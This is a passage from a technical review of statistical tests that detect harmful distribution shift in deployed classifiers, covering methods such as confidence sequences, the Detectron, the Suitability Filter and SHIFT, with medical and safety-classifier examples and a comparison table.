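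Shekhar and Ramdas compute two confidence sequences, one from the oldest case forwards and one from the newest case backwards. After a change, the backward sequence soon settles on the new error rate while the forward one still reflects the old rate. The procedure raises an alarm when their intervals no longer overlap. Without a tolerance or a direction, it also raises alarms when accuracy improves.

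The guarantee is also different, because it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever raising one. If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) cases. A hospital that processes 10,000 X-rays a month and accepts one false alarm a year on average would set α to 1 in 240,000. Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a simpler detector that limits the chance of any false alarm, but its delay grows with the length of the quiet period, roughly in proportion to the square root of that length when the period is long.

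Betting methods do not automatically distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried conformal test martingales, which bet against the hypothesis that the data distribution stays the same. These gave similar results for a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, and consistently detected only sharp drifts. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Prinster and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that adapts to mild covariate shifts, quickly detects harmful shifts, and diagnoses them as concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts.

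### A monitor for safety classifiers

Many operators instead monitor a sliding window of recent scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four safety classifiers, which judge whether text sent to a language model is harmful. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference window of the same size, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

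In 800 runs with five types of shift, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began 91.5% of the time. In 86.8% of runs, it both did this and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 texts. The monitor's thresholds control false alarms only over the length of stream that Leong tested. Mixed traffic like that of a real service also made false alarms 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor. For each classifier, a martingale detector raised false alarms on at most 1% of 200 streams without a shift, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the sliding window, but it has no proven guarantee for unlimited monitoring.

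Leong warns that the study measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The reference texts were harmless, while the shifted ones were mostly harmful. An accurate safety classifier should score the two differently, so many of the alarms may have come from classifiers that were working correctly. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often such a monitor would detect a failing classifier.

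### Training classifiers to disagree

Without new labels, an operator can look for cases where the reference data are consistent with more than one answer. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate on the developers' X-rays, but one relies mainly on the opacity of the lungs and the other on their texture. If they give different answers for an image from a new machine, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the deployed classifier.

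Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron:

1. Train another classifier of the same type to give the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new sample.
2. Remove the new cases on which it disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat this until there are up to five classifiers.
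3. Do the same with held-out reference samples of equal size, to learn how much disagreement is possible when nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new sample exceeds 95% of those reference results.

Step 3 allows for some disagreement, because a flexible classifier can always make exceptions for a few cases. Training also gives one extra correct answer on the training data more weight than disagreement on the entire new sample. Another version of the test averages the class probabilities of all the classifiers and compares the uncertainty of these averages between the two samples.

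Ginsberg and colleagues ran the test on photographs that other researchers had collected to imitate an older collection, on tissue slides from different hospitals, and on heart disease records from different health systems. The deployed classifiers lost accuracy on all three. The next table gives detection rates over 100 random new samples for the version based on uncertainty. It also gives the best result from a rival method and the result for Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs, the method that did best in *Failing Loudly*.

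| Data | New cases | Detectron | Best rival | Tests on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 35% | 33% | 7% |
| Photographs | 20 | 56% | 52% | 5% |
| Photographs | 50 | 92% | 74% | 12% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97% | 42% | 16% |
| Tissue slides | 20 | 100% | 62% | 38% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 100% | 89% | 87% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 15% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 88% | 51% | 22% |
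| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 98% | 46% |

Detecting a shift from ten unlabelled slides is impressive and would be useful to a hospital that has just installed a new machine. But these experiments tested the null hypothesis that the two samples come from the same distribution, and every shift in the table was harmful, so the table doesn't show how often the Detectron would raise an alarm about a large but harmless shift. The researchers prove that enough extra disagreement implies a change in the inputs, but not that accuracy has fallen, because the deployed classifier may be right wherever the others disagree with it.

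There is some evidence that disagreement indicates errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, accuracy rose on the photographs that all of them still agreed on, so the deployed classifier was wrong more often on the disputed photographs. The researchers warn that the test can miss harmful shifts if the type of classifier is too simple. Step 3 normally takes 100 rounds, each with up to five classifiers, but the operator can complete it before deployment.

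### Estimating errors without labels

A more direct method is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In *Sequential harmful shift detection without labels*, Amoukou and colleagues argue that this can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognize the kinds of cases that the first handles badly. They use labelled reference data to find a threshold of predicted error above which most cases have high actual error, then monitor the share of new cases above it, so they don't rely on the second model's exact predictions.

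Suppose 14% of reference cases have high errors. The second model flags 12% of reference cases, made up of 10% of all reference cases that have high errors and 2% that do not. If it later flags 18% of new cases, and still wrongly flags at most 2%, then at least 16% of new cases have high errors. This exceeds the original 14%, so the test raises an alarm if the difference is larger than the allowance for chance. If the model flags 15% instead, the lower limit is 13% and this comparison gives no alarm. The researchers therefore prefer a more sensitive version, which compares the lower limit with the 10% that the model correctly flagged in the reference data.

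The guarantee against false alarms depends on those two points not growing. If a new machine produces odd but harmless images and the second model wrongly flags eight points instead of two, an alarm can go off without any rise in errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic experiments, but an operator can't check the assumption on new data without labels. D-SOS has the same weakness when it uses a proxy score, but Amoukou and colleagues state the condition precisely and build their test around it.

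Their largest experiment used four tabular datasets and 7,273 artificial shifts. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the threshold method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These rates aren't entirely comparable, because the researchers counted a shift as harmful if the method being tested would have flagged it using the true errors. This gave 2,971 harmful shifts for the threshold method and only 1,218 for the average.

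They also trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and to later years. The threshold method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false, while the average method detected 1%. The tolerance was zero, so even a tiny rise in errors counted as harmful, which makes missing about half of these shifts less serious.

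*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) reverses the burden of proof, as in a non-inferiority trial, by taking as its null hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m. The filter declares the classifier suitable only if the test rejects this hypothesis, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". It uses labelled held-out cases to learn how to estimate the probability that each prediction is right from 12 signals in the classifier's outputs, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two classes. It then uses a t-test to compare the average estimate in the two samples.

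The averages have to match the true accuracies. If the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the reference data but overestimates it by four points on the new data, a real loss of four points looks like no loss. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small new sample to measure the overestimate and subtracting it from the margin, so a margin of three points would become minus one. But with 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the overestimate has a standard error of roughly three points, as large as the original margin.

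They tested the filter with a margin of zero and without this correction. On satellite images from new periods and regions, 91.9% of its decisions were right, and it wrongly marked the classifier as suitable in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. Accuracy fell by more than three points in 8,400 of nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images, and the filter marked the classifier as suitable in none of those 8,400. The trials provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse 46 sets of images and three trained versions of the classifier in different combinations.

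The filter covers only covariate shift. The hospitals could use it to approve a new machine, but a classifier that had become inaccurate under a new definition of pneumonia would also pass. If they ran the filter every month, they would need to correct for repeated testing.

### Losses that an average hides

A test of average accuracy can miss serious harm to a minority of patients. If the error rate rises by 20 percentage points for a tenth of patients and stays the same for the rest, the overall error rate rises by two points. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with a five-point tolerance would classify this increase as benign.

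*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a test for performance losses within subgroups. The operator chooses a tolerance and a minimum subgroup size, and the null hypothesis is that no subgroup of at least that size has lost more performance than the tolerance allows. SHIFT tests separately for losses due to changes in the inputs and losses due to changes in how the inputs relate to the labels. Like D-SOS with sample splitting, it uses part of the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and the rest to test that subgroup.

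In one example, the researchers took a model that predicts unplanned readmissions and moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but it fell by 15.4 points for a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. If that subgroup had made up the same share of patients at both hospitals, its loss would account for the entire average loss. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a factor, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this figure from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test for changes in the inputs no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

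In another example, a model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy on average in Louisiana, and 19.4 points in a subgroup containing half of the people. Updating the model only for that subgroup raised its AUC (a measure of how well it separates people with public insurance from those without it) from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it on everyone raised it to 0.73. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the subgroup update is uncertain.

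SHIFT needs labels in both samples, and its search for subgroups uses up data. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a change in the labels of one subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the best competing method. A hospital that already knows which wards or patient groups it is worried about would do better to test those directly, correcting for the number of groups.

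The table compares what an operator needs to use each method. All of them need labelled reference data except the safety-classifier monitor, D-SOS with a label-free score, and Shekhar and Ramdas's method when the operator uses it to track something other than errors.

| Method | Labels for the new data | What it tests | Margin | Valid under repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SOS (Kamulete) | Only for an error score | Whether outlier scores got worse | None in the standard p-value | Only with a correction |
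| Risk tracking (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Yes, but they can be late | Whether average loss rose | Yes, in units of loss | Yes |
| Backward confidence sequences (Shekhar and Ramdas) | Yes, to track errors | Whether a chosen quantity changed | None | Yes, limits how often false alarms occur |
| Sliding-window monitor (Leong) | No | Whether the distribution of scores changed | None | Only over the tested length of stream |
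| Detectron (Ginsberg and colleagues) | No | Whether classifiers can disagree more easily on the new data | None | Only with a correction |
| Error estimator (*Sequential harmful shift detection without labels*) | No | Whether high errors became more common | Yes, in the share of high errors | Yes, if wrong flags do not become more common |
| Suitability filter (Pouget and colleagues) | No, but a few help to correct the margin | Whether any loss of accuracy is within the margin | Yes, in accuracy | Only with a correction |
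| SHIFT (Singh and colleagues) | Yes | Whether any sufficiently large subgroup lost accuracy | Yes, plus a minimum subgroup size | Only with a correction |
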